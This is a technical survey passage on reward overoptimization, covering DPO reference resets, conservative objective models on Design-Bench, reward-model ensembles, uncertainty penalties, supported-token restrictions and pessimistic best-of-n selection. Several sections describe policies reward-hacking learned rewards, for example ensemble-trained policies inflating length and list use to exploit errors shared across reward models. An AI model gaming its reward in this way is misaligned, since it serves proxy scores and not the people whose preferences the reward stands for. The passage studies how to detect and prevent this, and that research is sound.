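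Their explanation is that, under the DPO loss, a pair hardly affects training once the policy separates its two responses much more widely than the reference does. If the policy has meanwhile started to move probability onto unjudged text, little corrects this. Updating the reference reduces the gap, so the comparisons affect training again. On a small artificial problem, the updates reduced the probability of unjudged sequences.

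Hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 to 27.7%, from 15.9% with DPO. Direct comparisons on 500 prompts were less consistent. For summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, hard updates beat DPO 49.4% to 41.0% (the rest were ties), but soft updates lost 40.0% to 47.8%. Each difference has a standard error of about four points. At high KL divergence, the updated methods kept higher quality scores than the original methods, which is the best evidence that they did more than weaken the penalty. GPT-4 was the only judge throughout, as Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge.

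Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit for DPO but a large one for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table gives win rates for summaries, as judged by a gold model.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
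| Reinforcement learning with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets did better than a weaker penalty, although the formula above implies that the two should do equally well. Resets also did better than a penalty that weakened in step with them, but by less. At similar learned rewards, the policy trained with resets had a much higher gold score. The path that training takes must therefore matter, as well as the policy it is moving toward.

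### Flat regions of the learned reward

They attribute the difference to flatness. Long training at each stage tends to bring the policy to a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely alter its learned reward. Under some assumptions, the reward model also gives similar scores to similar responses from such a policy. If the true reward also changes gradually, a large gap in score between two similar responses must be an error in the reward model, so a policy in a flat region encounters fewer of these errors.

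The last step is a theorem that gives a lower bound on the reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most g, but in a share P of the policy's pairs, the responses are similar and the reward model's scores differ by more than K, where K > g. The excess loss is then at least 2[σ(K) − σ(g)]²P, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For K = 3, g = 1 and P = 10%, this is about 0.01. The proof linking flat parameters to similar scores assumes normally distributed actions, which language models don't have. In a run with resets, however, the length of the gradient, the sensitivity to parameter changes and the reward model's loss on current responses fell together late in each stage.

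Gradient regularization steers training toward flat regions directly, by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient length from the objective. To estimate the gradient of this penalty, the training code computes the objective's gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. On chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, gradient regularization gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Reference resets gave 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, which is no better than an ordinary KL penalty at the two larger sizes. The benefit of resets seems to depend on the task, while gradient regularization was more dependable.

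Flatness still depends only on the learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model could be flat in regions where it is wrong, and that gradient regularization might then lead the policy into them. The regularizer fails in a related way in the toy problem. The learned reward has a slope of 2 everywhere, so the regularizer subtracts the same amount at every x and never stops the policy.

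### What a ratio test would cost

No published work appears to have run a full ratio test on a language model, using human judgements to decide whether to accept each step and how large the next can be. The closest procedure is in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026), which deals with predictions that change the behaviour they predict, as a bank's lending rule may change how people apply for loans. The algorithm deploys a trial decision, measures the result, and applies a ratio test that allows for estimation error.

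For language models, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) accepts or rejects parts of each update using a model's estimate of how far each part would shift the objective and the policy, without any fresh judgement. Its theorem guarantees steady improvement if the estimated shifts match the true ones.

Truth checks are easy when an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded the correctness of all 25,600 responses in a training run, alongside the scores from a language-model judge. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. So if the average score rose by 0.10 between two steps, the true accuracy must have risen by 0.08 to 0.12, or 0.8 to 1.2 times as much. The researchers used these figures to evaluate the judge, not to control training.

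Without an answer key, a developer could have the old and new policies answer the same prompts and ask people which answer is better. The reward model predicts a win rate for the new policy, and the ratio is the measured lead over 50% divided by the predicted lead. Suppose the predicted win rate is 55%. To tell this apart from no improvement, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about

(1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,080 comparisons

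Here 1.645 is the normal distribution's cut-off for a 5% error, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the split is near 50%. Choosing the next radius takes more votes, because the developer also has to distinguish a ratio of 0.75 from one of 0.10.

| Predicted win rate | Comparisons to tell a ratio of 1 from 0 | Comparisons to tell 0.75 from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 270 | 640 |
| 55% | 1,080 | 2,560 |
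| 52% | 6,800 | 16,000 |
| 51% | 27,000 | 64,000 |

Noisy judgements further increase the number of comparisons needed. If noise flips a quarter of the votes at random, a true win rate of 55% shows up as 52.5%, and the test needs four times as many comparisons. A developer who cares about several measures, such as helpfulness and safety, needs an estimate of each.

A test at 55% would roughly double the number of labels in each round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Testing every update of the online method by Asghari and colleagues would be too noisy to be useful, because 64 choices give a win rate with a standard error of six points. Their offline baseline kept the best of about 20 saved policies, chosen by win rate on 1,000 prompts. With people instead of simulated judges, that selection would take about 20,000 comparisons, as many as the best online version used for all its training.

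The tests also take time. If each set of judgements takes two days, 20 tests take 40 days. While waiting for each result, the developer must either pause training or continue from a policy that may fail its test.

Developers could save some labels by using the same ones to train the reward model and to test whether a new policy is better than its predecessor. In both of those experiments, each comparison was between two responses from the same policy, which is enough for training but not for the test. Pairs with one response from each policy would serve both purposes. Even if the new policy failed the test, the labels would supply training data from the region where the reward model had been wrong.

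## Conservative models in offline design optimization

Offline model-based optimization deals with design problems in which no new measurements can be made during the search. For example, a laboratory may have measured several thousand proteins, materials or robot bodies and want a better one, but have the budget to test only its final proposals. The algorithm receives a fixed dataset of designs and their measured scores, and returns a small batch of new designs, often 128, which the laboratory tests once. A developer who trains a policy against a reward model without collecting new judgements is in much the same position.

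Offline optimization can sometimes find a design better than any in the dataset without testing new ones. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason why. Suppose a robot's speed is the sum of one contribution from its front legs and another from its back legs. The dataset may contain the best front legs on one robot and the best back legs on another. With a model that has learned both contributions, an optimizer can combine those legs in a robot that nobody has built.

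### Why gradient ascent on a plain model fails

The obvious method is to fit a neural network to the scores by ordinary regression, start from a good design in the data, and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's prediction. Trabucco and colleagues (2022) ran 200 such steps from each of the 128 best designs in the data. In the Ant task, where the aim is to make a simulated four-legged robot run fast, the best starting design scored 0.565, but the best of the 128 final designs scored only 0.293.

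Like the engineering optimizers described earlier, the ascent moves towards the surrogate's overestimates. There are many of these because good designs usually occupy a tiny part of the space. In D'Kitty, another robot task, changing the angle of one leg can ruin an otherwise good design. Keeping every proposal very close to the data would avoid most of the errors but also rule out most of the improvements.

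Low average error doesn't solve this, as the three-response example showed. Even when errors average zero, the top-rated candidate in a large pool tends to be overrated. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that, for errors with standard deviation σ and normal-like tails, picking from 10,000 candidates inflates the winner's rating by at most 6.1σ on average, and by at least 2.4σ in some problems.

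*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem that limits what any offline method can do. The theorem concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average, and can easily minimize them with truth checks. But no algorithm that works from a fixed sample of reasonable size can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the sample almost never reveals where the minimum is. This limit applies to conservative models too, so their guarantees have to be about something other than finding the optimum.

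### Training a model against its own optimizer

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed how the network learns and left the optimizer alone. Their method, COMs for short, repeats three steps throughout training:

1. Take a batch of designs from the data.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each one on the current network. The end points are the adversarial inputs, which are the kind of designs that the optimizer would later find.
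3. Update the network to reduce the loss

½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_adv[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

Here f is the network's prediction, y is the measured score, and the averages are over the data and the adversarial inputs. The first term fits the scores. The second, weighted by α, lowers predictions at the adversarial inputs and raises them on the data. Without the raising part, the network could reduce the loss by predicting low scores everywhere, including for designs with known scores. In *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Sotirov, Paine and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with a quantum circuit and dropped each part in turn on a function of one variable. They found that both parts were important.

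The right α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues replaced a fixed α with a constraint. The average prediction at the adversarial inputs may exceed the average on the data by at most τ. During training, α rises while the gap is larger than τ and falls while it is smaller. They standardized the scores first, so they could use τ = 0.5 for every task with continuous variables and τ = 2 for every discrete one. The constraint probably also keeps a very flexible network from reducing the loss forever by lowering its predictions at the adversarial inputs without changing those on the data. This could happen with a fixed α, but under the constraint α falls to zero once the gap is small enough.

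After training, the optimizer starts from the best design in the dataset and runs gradient ascent for 50 steps. The last design is the proposal. Using the same number of steps as in training keeps the optimizer in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

### A lower bound on visited designs

Trabucco and colleagues (2021) prove that, if α is large enough, the average prediction at the designs the optimizer reaches is no higher than their average true score. They assume the following:

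- The true objective changes at a limited rate, and the network can change at a sufficiently higher rate.
- The network is so wide that each update changes its predictions almost linearly (the neural tangent kernel approximation).
- The ascent includes some random noise, so that every design has a positive probability of being an adversarial input.

The proof proceeds one update at a time. Lowering the prediction at one design also lowers it at designs that the network treats as similar, and raising predictions on the data likewise raises them at similar designs. Averaged over the adversarial inputs, the combined effect of the extra term never raises predictions, so a large enough α eventually outweighs the overestimates.

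The result holds on average over many starting points, so the network may still overrate a particular design. It also gives no value for α. If the final proposal differs from the adversarial inputs seen in training, the bound is looser by an amount that grows with the distance between them.

If a model's predictions are lower bounds on the true scores, the design a laboratory chooses will score at least as well as predicted, but it may still be a bad design. For example, a model that predicts minus one million for every design satisfies the bound but gives the optimizer no direction. Trust-region theorems do describe where the search ends up, but they require checking designs against the true objective.

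Qian and colleagues prove an offline result about the destination. They consider gradient descent on a convex function, within a region of diameter D. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point the optimizer visits, then after T steps the result is within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum, where G is the largest true gradient in the region. More steps shrink the first term, and the second remains. Accuracy along the optimizer's path is therefore enough, and the surrogate can be wrong elsewhere. But the condition concerns gradients, and lowering the predictions at the end of a path doesn't make the gradients along it accurate. A laboratory also can't check the condition using only a fixed dataset.

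### A conservative line in the toy problem

In the toy problem, the plain learned reward is the line 2y − 1. Let the adversarial inputs be the data points shifted upwards by δ. A line with slope w predicts wδ more at the shifted inputs than at the originals, so the extra term in the loss is αδw. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to w to zero gives w − 2 + αδ = 0. The slope therefore falls from 2 to

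w = 2 − αδ

and the intercept stays at −1. The line has no maximum unless αδ is exactly 2, which makes it flat. Below 2, the optimizer can raise the learned reward forever by moving up, and above 2 it can do so by moving down.

With αδ = 1, the slope is 1. Under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, the policy's mean equals the slope, so it moves from 2 to 1 and the gain in true reward rises from 0 to 1, the maximum possible. Keeping the original linear model and doubling the KL coefficient gives the same policy. For a linear model, then, a stronger KL penalty can achieve the same effect as conservative training.

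Suppose the developer drops the KL penalty and relies on a fixed number of steps, as COMs do. Gradient ascent then shifts each point by δ = sw, where w is the slope and s is the step size times the number of steps. Substituting this into the formula for the slope gives w = 2/(1 + αs). With α = 1 and s = 1, both the slope and the shift are 1. The table shows what happens if the final ascent is shorter or longer than the one in training.

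| Steps, relative to training | Plain line: mean reached | Plain line: true gain | Conservative line: mean reached | Conservative line: predicted gain | Conservative line: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Same | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Double | 4 | −8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four times | 8 | −48 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

The conservative line's prediction is a lower bound up to x = 1, the distance used in training, and too high beyond that. A longer ascent therefore still overoptimizes, though more slowly than with the plain line. Ascent on the plain line also reaches the optimum if the developer stops it after half the steps.

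This example worked because the shift happened to equal the distance to the optimum. With α = 1 and other fixed shifts, the line still gives the exact average true reward at the shifted inputs, so the lower bound holds. But a shift of 0.5 leads the policy only to 0.5, a shift of 2 makes the line flat, and a shift of 3 makes it slope the wrong way.

A more flexible model gets more protection from the same loss. Suppose the model can choose its prediction at each y independently and has plenty of data. Write μ(y) for the density of the adversarial inputs and q(y) for that of the data. The loss is then lowest when the prediction is

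R(y) − α [μ(y)/q(y) − 1]

where R is the true reward. With δ = 1 and α = 1, this lowers the prediction by 11 points at y = 3 and by 89 points at y = 5, so the learned reward has a maximum and the optimizer stops. Averaged over the adversarial inputs, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence of μ from q, the same divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalty. A real network is somewhere between the line and this ideal, and where exactly depends on how it generalizes.

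### Scores on Design-Bench

Design-Bench has eight tasks, each with a dataset and an "oracle" that scores new designs. For two DNA-binding tasks, researchers had measured every possible sequence, so the oracle looks up the answer. For the robot tasks, the oracle runs a simulation, and for superconducting materials, it is a model trained on measurements. For most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best designs, such as the top 60% for the two robot bodies. A score of 0 is the worst design in the full dataset and 1 is the best, so new designs can score above 1.

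The table covers seven tasks. It leaves out ChEMBL, a drug-discovery task that later critics dropped. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Task | Variables | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, best of 128 | COMs, best of 128 | COMs, median of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, short | 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.497 |
| DNA binding, longer | 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 | 0.465 |
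| Image-classifier architecture | 64 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 | 0.287 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.386 |
| Ant robot | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 5,126 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.375 |

The best COMs proposal beat the best design in the data on every task, by between 0.02 and more than 1, but the median proposal clearly beat it on only one. Much of the improvement therefore depends on testing 128 proposals against the true objective at the end, and a laboratory that could test only one should expect a result closer to the median. Scoring methods by their best proposal also favours those with erratic results. On Ant, the best proposal from an evolutionary method called CMA-ES had the highest average score, 1.214, while its median proposal scored −0.045.

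Trabucco and colleagues' original 2021 comparison covered seven tasks and included methods that generate designs directly and several versions of gradient ascent. COMs averaged 0.985, and the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several networks, averaged 0.852. The Hopper task accounts for most of this lead. Without it, COMs average 0.81, and MINs, a method that learns to generate a design from a desired score, averages 0.80.

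The more convincing result is that COMs depend less on when the ascent stops. The researchers plotted the true score, which the algorithm never saw, at every step. Plain gradient ascent did well for a while and then got worse, so its result depended on stopping at the right step. COMs stayed near their best score over a wide range of steps. This is better than the toy line did, and suggests that real networks gain some of the protection that the flexible model had.

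### Problems with the benchmark

Critics have focused on the oracles. *ExPT* (2023), which introduced a rival method, excluded three of the eight tasks. On Hopper, which accounts for most of COMs' lead, the oracle gave the designs in the dataset much lower scores than the dataset recorded. On ChEMBL, all methods performed nearly the same. On Superconductor, the oracle's predictions correlated only weakly with the scores in the data, although Trabucco and colleagues (2022) report a rank correlation of 0.92 on held-out materials.

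Even a rank correlation of 0.92 wouldn't guarantee that a learned oracle scores proposals accurately, because the oracle is another surrogate. It was trained on more data than the methods received, including better designs, but a proposal may still get a high score by exploiting its errors. Trabucco and colleagues accept that these oracles may not always be accurate, and consider this a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding laboratory experiments. Results from the exact DNA tables are more reliable, and on the shorter DNA task COMs did no better than plain gradient ascent.

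The final benchmark omits two of the seven tasks in the 2021 comparison, the ones on fluorescent proteins and gene expression, because the methods scored nearly the same on them. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865.

### Methods and results from 2026

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of the tasks. The table shows scores for the best of 128 proposals.

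| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, short | DNA, longer | Mean rank among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Learning to rank | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |

COMs' advantage over gradient ascent came entirely from the two robot tasks. On the other three tasks, conservative training made the average result slightly worse. A likely explanation is that the plain network extrapolates badly for robot bodies but well enough elsewhere that caution does more harm than good.

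Qian and colleagues' own method, UGTL, had the best mean rank, 3.1. It links real designs from the dataset into paths of gradual improvement. Each step goes to a nearby design, preferably in the direction that a group of networks predicts to be better. This preference is weaker where the networks disagree. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, learns from these paths and then produces new ones that should end 30% or 50% above the best score in the data. The idea comes from their theorem about accuracy along the optimizer's path, but they say the theorem only motivates the method and the theorem's conditions remain unverified.

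Learning to rank trains the surrogate to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's top choice is within ε of the best design in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true scores differ by more than ε. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive tighter error bounds for ranking than for regression under some conditions, and report that their ranking method outperformed twenty others. Comparing upper bounds can't prove that regression does worse, but the benchmark results also suggest that it does.

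This is less encouraging for language models, whose reward models already learn from comparisons and still suffer from overoptimization. In the toy problem, every line with a positive slope wrongly ranks y = 3 above y = 1, so a ranking loss can't help there. Lyu and colleagues also find that the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs is the largest source of error. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic extrapolation when the two are far enough apart.

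Other recent methods use a diffusion model to pull proposals back towards the data, train the surrogate's gradient to match improvements seen in the data, or train on artificial tasks before the real one. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) includes all three kinds among its baselines.

### Choosing α and the number of steps without truth checks

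Design-Bench forbids using the oracle to tune a method. For COMs, Trabucco and colleagues recommend making the model as conservative as possible while it still predicts held-out data well. In the toy problem, raising αδ from 0 to 1 increases the mean squared error on reference responses from 2 to 3, even though αδ = 1 gives the best policy. Choosing α by held-out error alone would always give α = 0. The data don't determine how much extra error to accept, so the developer has to decide.

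Fixing τ for all tasks avoids having to choose it for each one, but relies on experience with other tasks. Trabucco and colleagues could see that 0.5 and 2 worked well because their benchmark had true scores, but the same values may not work for a new kind of design. They also report that larger values of τ made the ascent more stable, which is odd because a larger τ permits a larger gap and so makes the model less conservative.

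The number of steps is also hard to choose. COMs use 50 throughout, and *Design-Bench* leaves an offline rule for choosing the number in plain gradient ascent to future work. Sotirov and colleagues used a single step to generate their adversarial inputs. On a function with many local peaks, their conservative version avoided very poor designs mainly by staying closer to the data, much as a limit on distance from the data would.

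Checking the true values of a few designs would help more than any of these rules. Ma and Zhao recommend testing the surrogate the way the laboratory will use it, by drawing a pool of candidates and checking only the one the surrogate scores highest. They fitted 432 surrogates to design tasks with known answers. The results of a similar audit, run for 120 rounds, had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the quality of the eventual search. The correlation was as low as 0.33 for the share of variance explained, a standard measure of accuracy.

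If the laboratory tests the surrogate's top-rated candidates from 59 pools and none is seriously overrated, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of top-rated candidates are. Checking random candidates instead would take about 60,000 tests to give the same assurance for pools of 1,000, because choosing the top-rated candidate selects for errors that random checks seldom find. The result applies only to the surrogate tested, so each new value of α needs its own 59 checks.

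## Conservative reward models for language models

Conservative objective models lower a surrogate's predictions at the designs an optimizer would find. Language model researchers have mostly used other methods. Some estimate how uncertain the reward model is about a response and lower the response's score accordingly. Others keep the policy from producing text unlike the reward model's training data. None of these methods uses new evaluations of the true objective, so each needs another way to tell where the learned reward is likely to be wrong.

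### Disagreement between reward models

One sign of a wrong score is that other reward models disagree with it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and tried three ways of combining their scores for a response:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

The minimum of the five reward models' scores doesn't overrate a response as long as at least one of the models doesn't overrate it. The mean isn't conservative, because one very high score can raise it a lot.

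A repeat of the gold-model experiment used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and five reward models that learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty overoptimized. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain mean did overoptimize with noisy labels. Under PPO, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to stop it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced the final score.

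Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so taking the minimum across models could just select the one with the lowest constant. To prevent this, they added a small loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

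The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. The models in an ensemble therefore disagreed more usefully when they came from separate pretraining runs. With the largest models and best-of-n, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

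Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the answers from a policy trained on an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

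The toy problem is an extreme case of this, because fitting a line to the same data five times gives the same line, so the ensemble members never disagree. If each line is instead fitted to its own sample of 1,000 reference responses, the lines' predictions at y = 3 have a standard deviation of about 0.3, but they are all too high by about 8. The variance grows with y², as the error does, so a variance penalty has the right shape. But it takes λ = 100 to stop the policy at the optimum, x = 1. With λ = 1, the policy goes on to x = 100. Ten times as much data makes the variance ten times smaller and leaves the error unchanged, so λ would then have to be 1,000.

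*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* has since proved a general version for ensembles that use the mean. If the members come independently from the same training process, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were trained on that process's average reward model, and the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking in the limit if the average reward model equals the true reward. If the average is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the one that training on the biased reward would produce.

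### Uncertainty from the last layer

Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single model. A reward model's last layer turns a response into a list of features, e(y), and multiplies them by a list of weights to get the score. Their uncertainty is

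U(y) = b √(e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(y)), with M = λI + Σ e(yᵢ) e(yᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that keeps M invertible, and b depends on the data and the desired confidence. M measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. A response with a feature of 1 in a given direction has an uncertainty of 0.01b if the squared features in the data add up to 10,000 in that direction, and 0.5b if they add up to 4.

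Their method, adversarial policy optimization, considers every set of last-layer weights within a confidence region around the fitted weights. It trains the policy for the weights in the region that make its lead over some reference responses look smallest. The reference responses can be answers that people marked as good. This inner problem has an exact solution, so training maximizes

E_p[S] − E_ref[S] − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β KL(p‖q)

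where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses.

The adversarial method is less pessimistic than subtracting U(y) from each response's score. Suppose half of a policy's responses have a feature of +1 in a direction the data barely cover, and the other half have −1. A penalty on each response lowers all the scores. But any change in that feature's weight that lowers one half's scores raises the other half's by the same amount, so the average stays the same and the adversarial method subtracts nothing.

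Zhang and colleagues found that U rose as the learned reward diverged from a gold model's score. They then trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labellers judged the results. The table gives the shares of comparisons that their method won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Chat: won–lost | Summaries: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
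| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43.0%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| Their method without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

On summaries, much of the improvement seems to come from the reference responses. Giving them to PPO cut the method's lead from 57 points to 16, and the method did far worse without them.

The error bound behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, for which the true reward is nearly linear in the features, apart from a constant that the formula drops. The toy problem violates this assumption because the line's only features are 1 and y, and the error comes from the missing feature y². With N reference responses, the penalty is bx/√N. The predicted gain, 2x, is also proportional to x, so subtracting the penalty only reduces the slope. Unless the slope reaches zero, only the KL penalty stops the policy.

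### Keeping to supported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, restrict which tokens the policy can use and leave the scores unchanged. Their reward model keeps its next-token output layer and is trained both to score responses and to imitate the preference data. The output layer estimates how likely each token is in the data, given the text before it. A token is supported if this probability is above zero.

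Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization, changes how reinforcement learning computes values. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after adding token a to text s. Reinforcement learning usually finds it by repeating an update, and the new method changes the update for unsupported tokens:

- If a is supported, the new Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].
- If a is unsupported, the new Q(s, a) is Q_min, the lowest possible value.

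Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text with a added, a′ is the policy's next token, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If two sets of values differ by at most D, one update leaves them at most γD apart, so repeated updates converge to a single set of values. In that set, an unsupported token never has a higher value than a supported one. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the restriction doesn't distort the choice among them.

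Dai and colleagues prove that the policy then improves at every step until it is the best of all policies that use only supported tokens. The best policy is the one that scores highest on r, which in training comes from the reward model, so the method converges to the highest learned reward that supported text can reach. The theorem applies to true reward only if the reward model is accurate on all such text. Dai and colleagues state that they assume a well-trained reward model.

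Suppose the toy problem's developer counts every response between −3 and 3 as supported. The learned reward rises throughout that range, so the supported policy with the highest learned reward always outputs y = 3. Its true reward is −3, two points below the reference policy's average.

A language model also gives almost every token some probability, so requiring a probability above zero would exclude almost nothing. Dai and colleagues use a threshold of 0.0001. Even then, if each token in a 200-token text has a probability of 1%, every token counts as supported, although the whole text has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

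The experiments suggest that support is still a useful signal. A reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the responses used only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% otherwise. With reward models of three sizes, the method reached the highest gold score, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the initial one in a separate test judged by GPT-4o.

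| Training steps | PPO | Minimum over an ensemble | Supported tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 50.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| 158 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |

### Worst-case rewards and a supervised loss

A reward model is only one of many reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best when an adversary picks among them. With L(S) for the average loss of reward function S on the comparisons, the objective is

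max over p, min over S: η {E_p[S] − E_base[S] − β KL(p‖q)} + L(S)

The baseline usually consists of the preferred responses in the data. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy only a small lead over the baseline. A response that appears in no comparison can't raise the policy's reward much, because the adversary can give it a low score without fitting the data any worse.

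Solving this directly for a language model would be very hard, but it reduces to something simple. If the set of reward functions is convex and meets some technical conditions, the order of max and min doesn't matter. For a fixed S, the best policy is then the familiar q(y) exp(S(y)/β)/Z, and the penalized reward equals β ln Z. Writing S in terms of that policy cancels ln Z, and apart from a constant the objective becomes

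−ηβ E_base[ln p(y)] + DPO loss

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses, so the developer only has to add it to DPO.

In the earlier example, A and B each won once and nobody judged a third response. If the probabilities of A and B each fall from 50% to 0.5%, DPO's loss doesn't change, but the added supervised loss rises from 0.69 to 5.3.

Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward against any well-covered policy shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. A policy is "well-covered" if a reward function that is nearly right on the data can't be badly wrong about that policy's lead over the baseline. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is in the set the adversary chooses from, and that the comparisons were generated from the true reward by the Bradley–Terry model. The bound contains a factor of (1 + exp(R))²,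 where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data but not how much data is enough.

In their experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the new loss beat DPO by 56% to 44% and by 54% to 46%. Each result comes from 150 examples, so sampling error could explain either one. Benchmark scores also improved, mostly by small amounts. Preferred responses kept a higher probability than under DPO, but the supervised loss directly rewards this, so it isn't separate evidence of better answers. Dai and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference. The combined loss beat their starting model 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% for DPO, though both usually lost to Dai and colleagues' own method.

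### Pessimism when choosing a response

Best-of-n has no training stage to regularize, so any caution has to enter when it selects a response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out when it goes wrong. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses, R the maximum reward, and C the coverage of some good policy, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n against that good policy is at most

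RC/n + ε√n

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by n. The table shows best-of-n applied to the three-response example, where C is the rare, overrated response.

| n | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.97 |
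| 100 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.26 |

With the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can improve on this rate in general, but that a different selection rule achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, which is the best possible. It samples from

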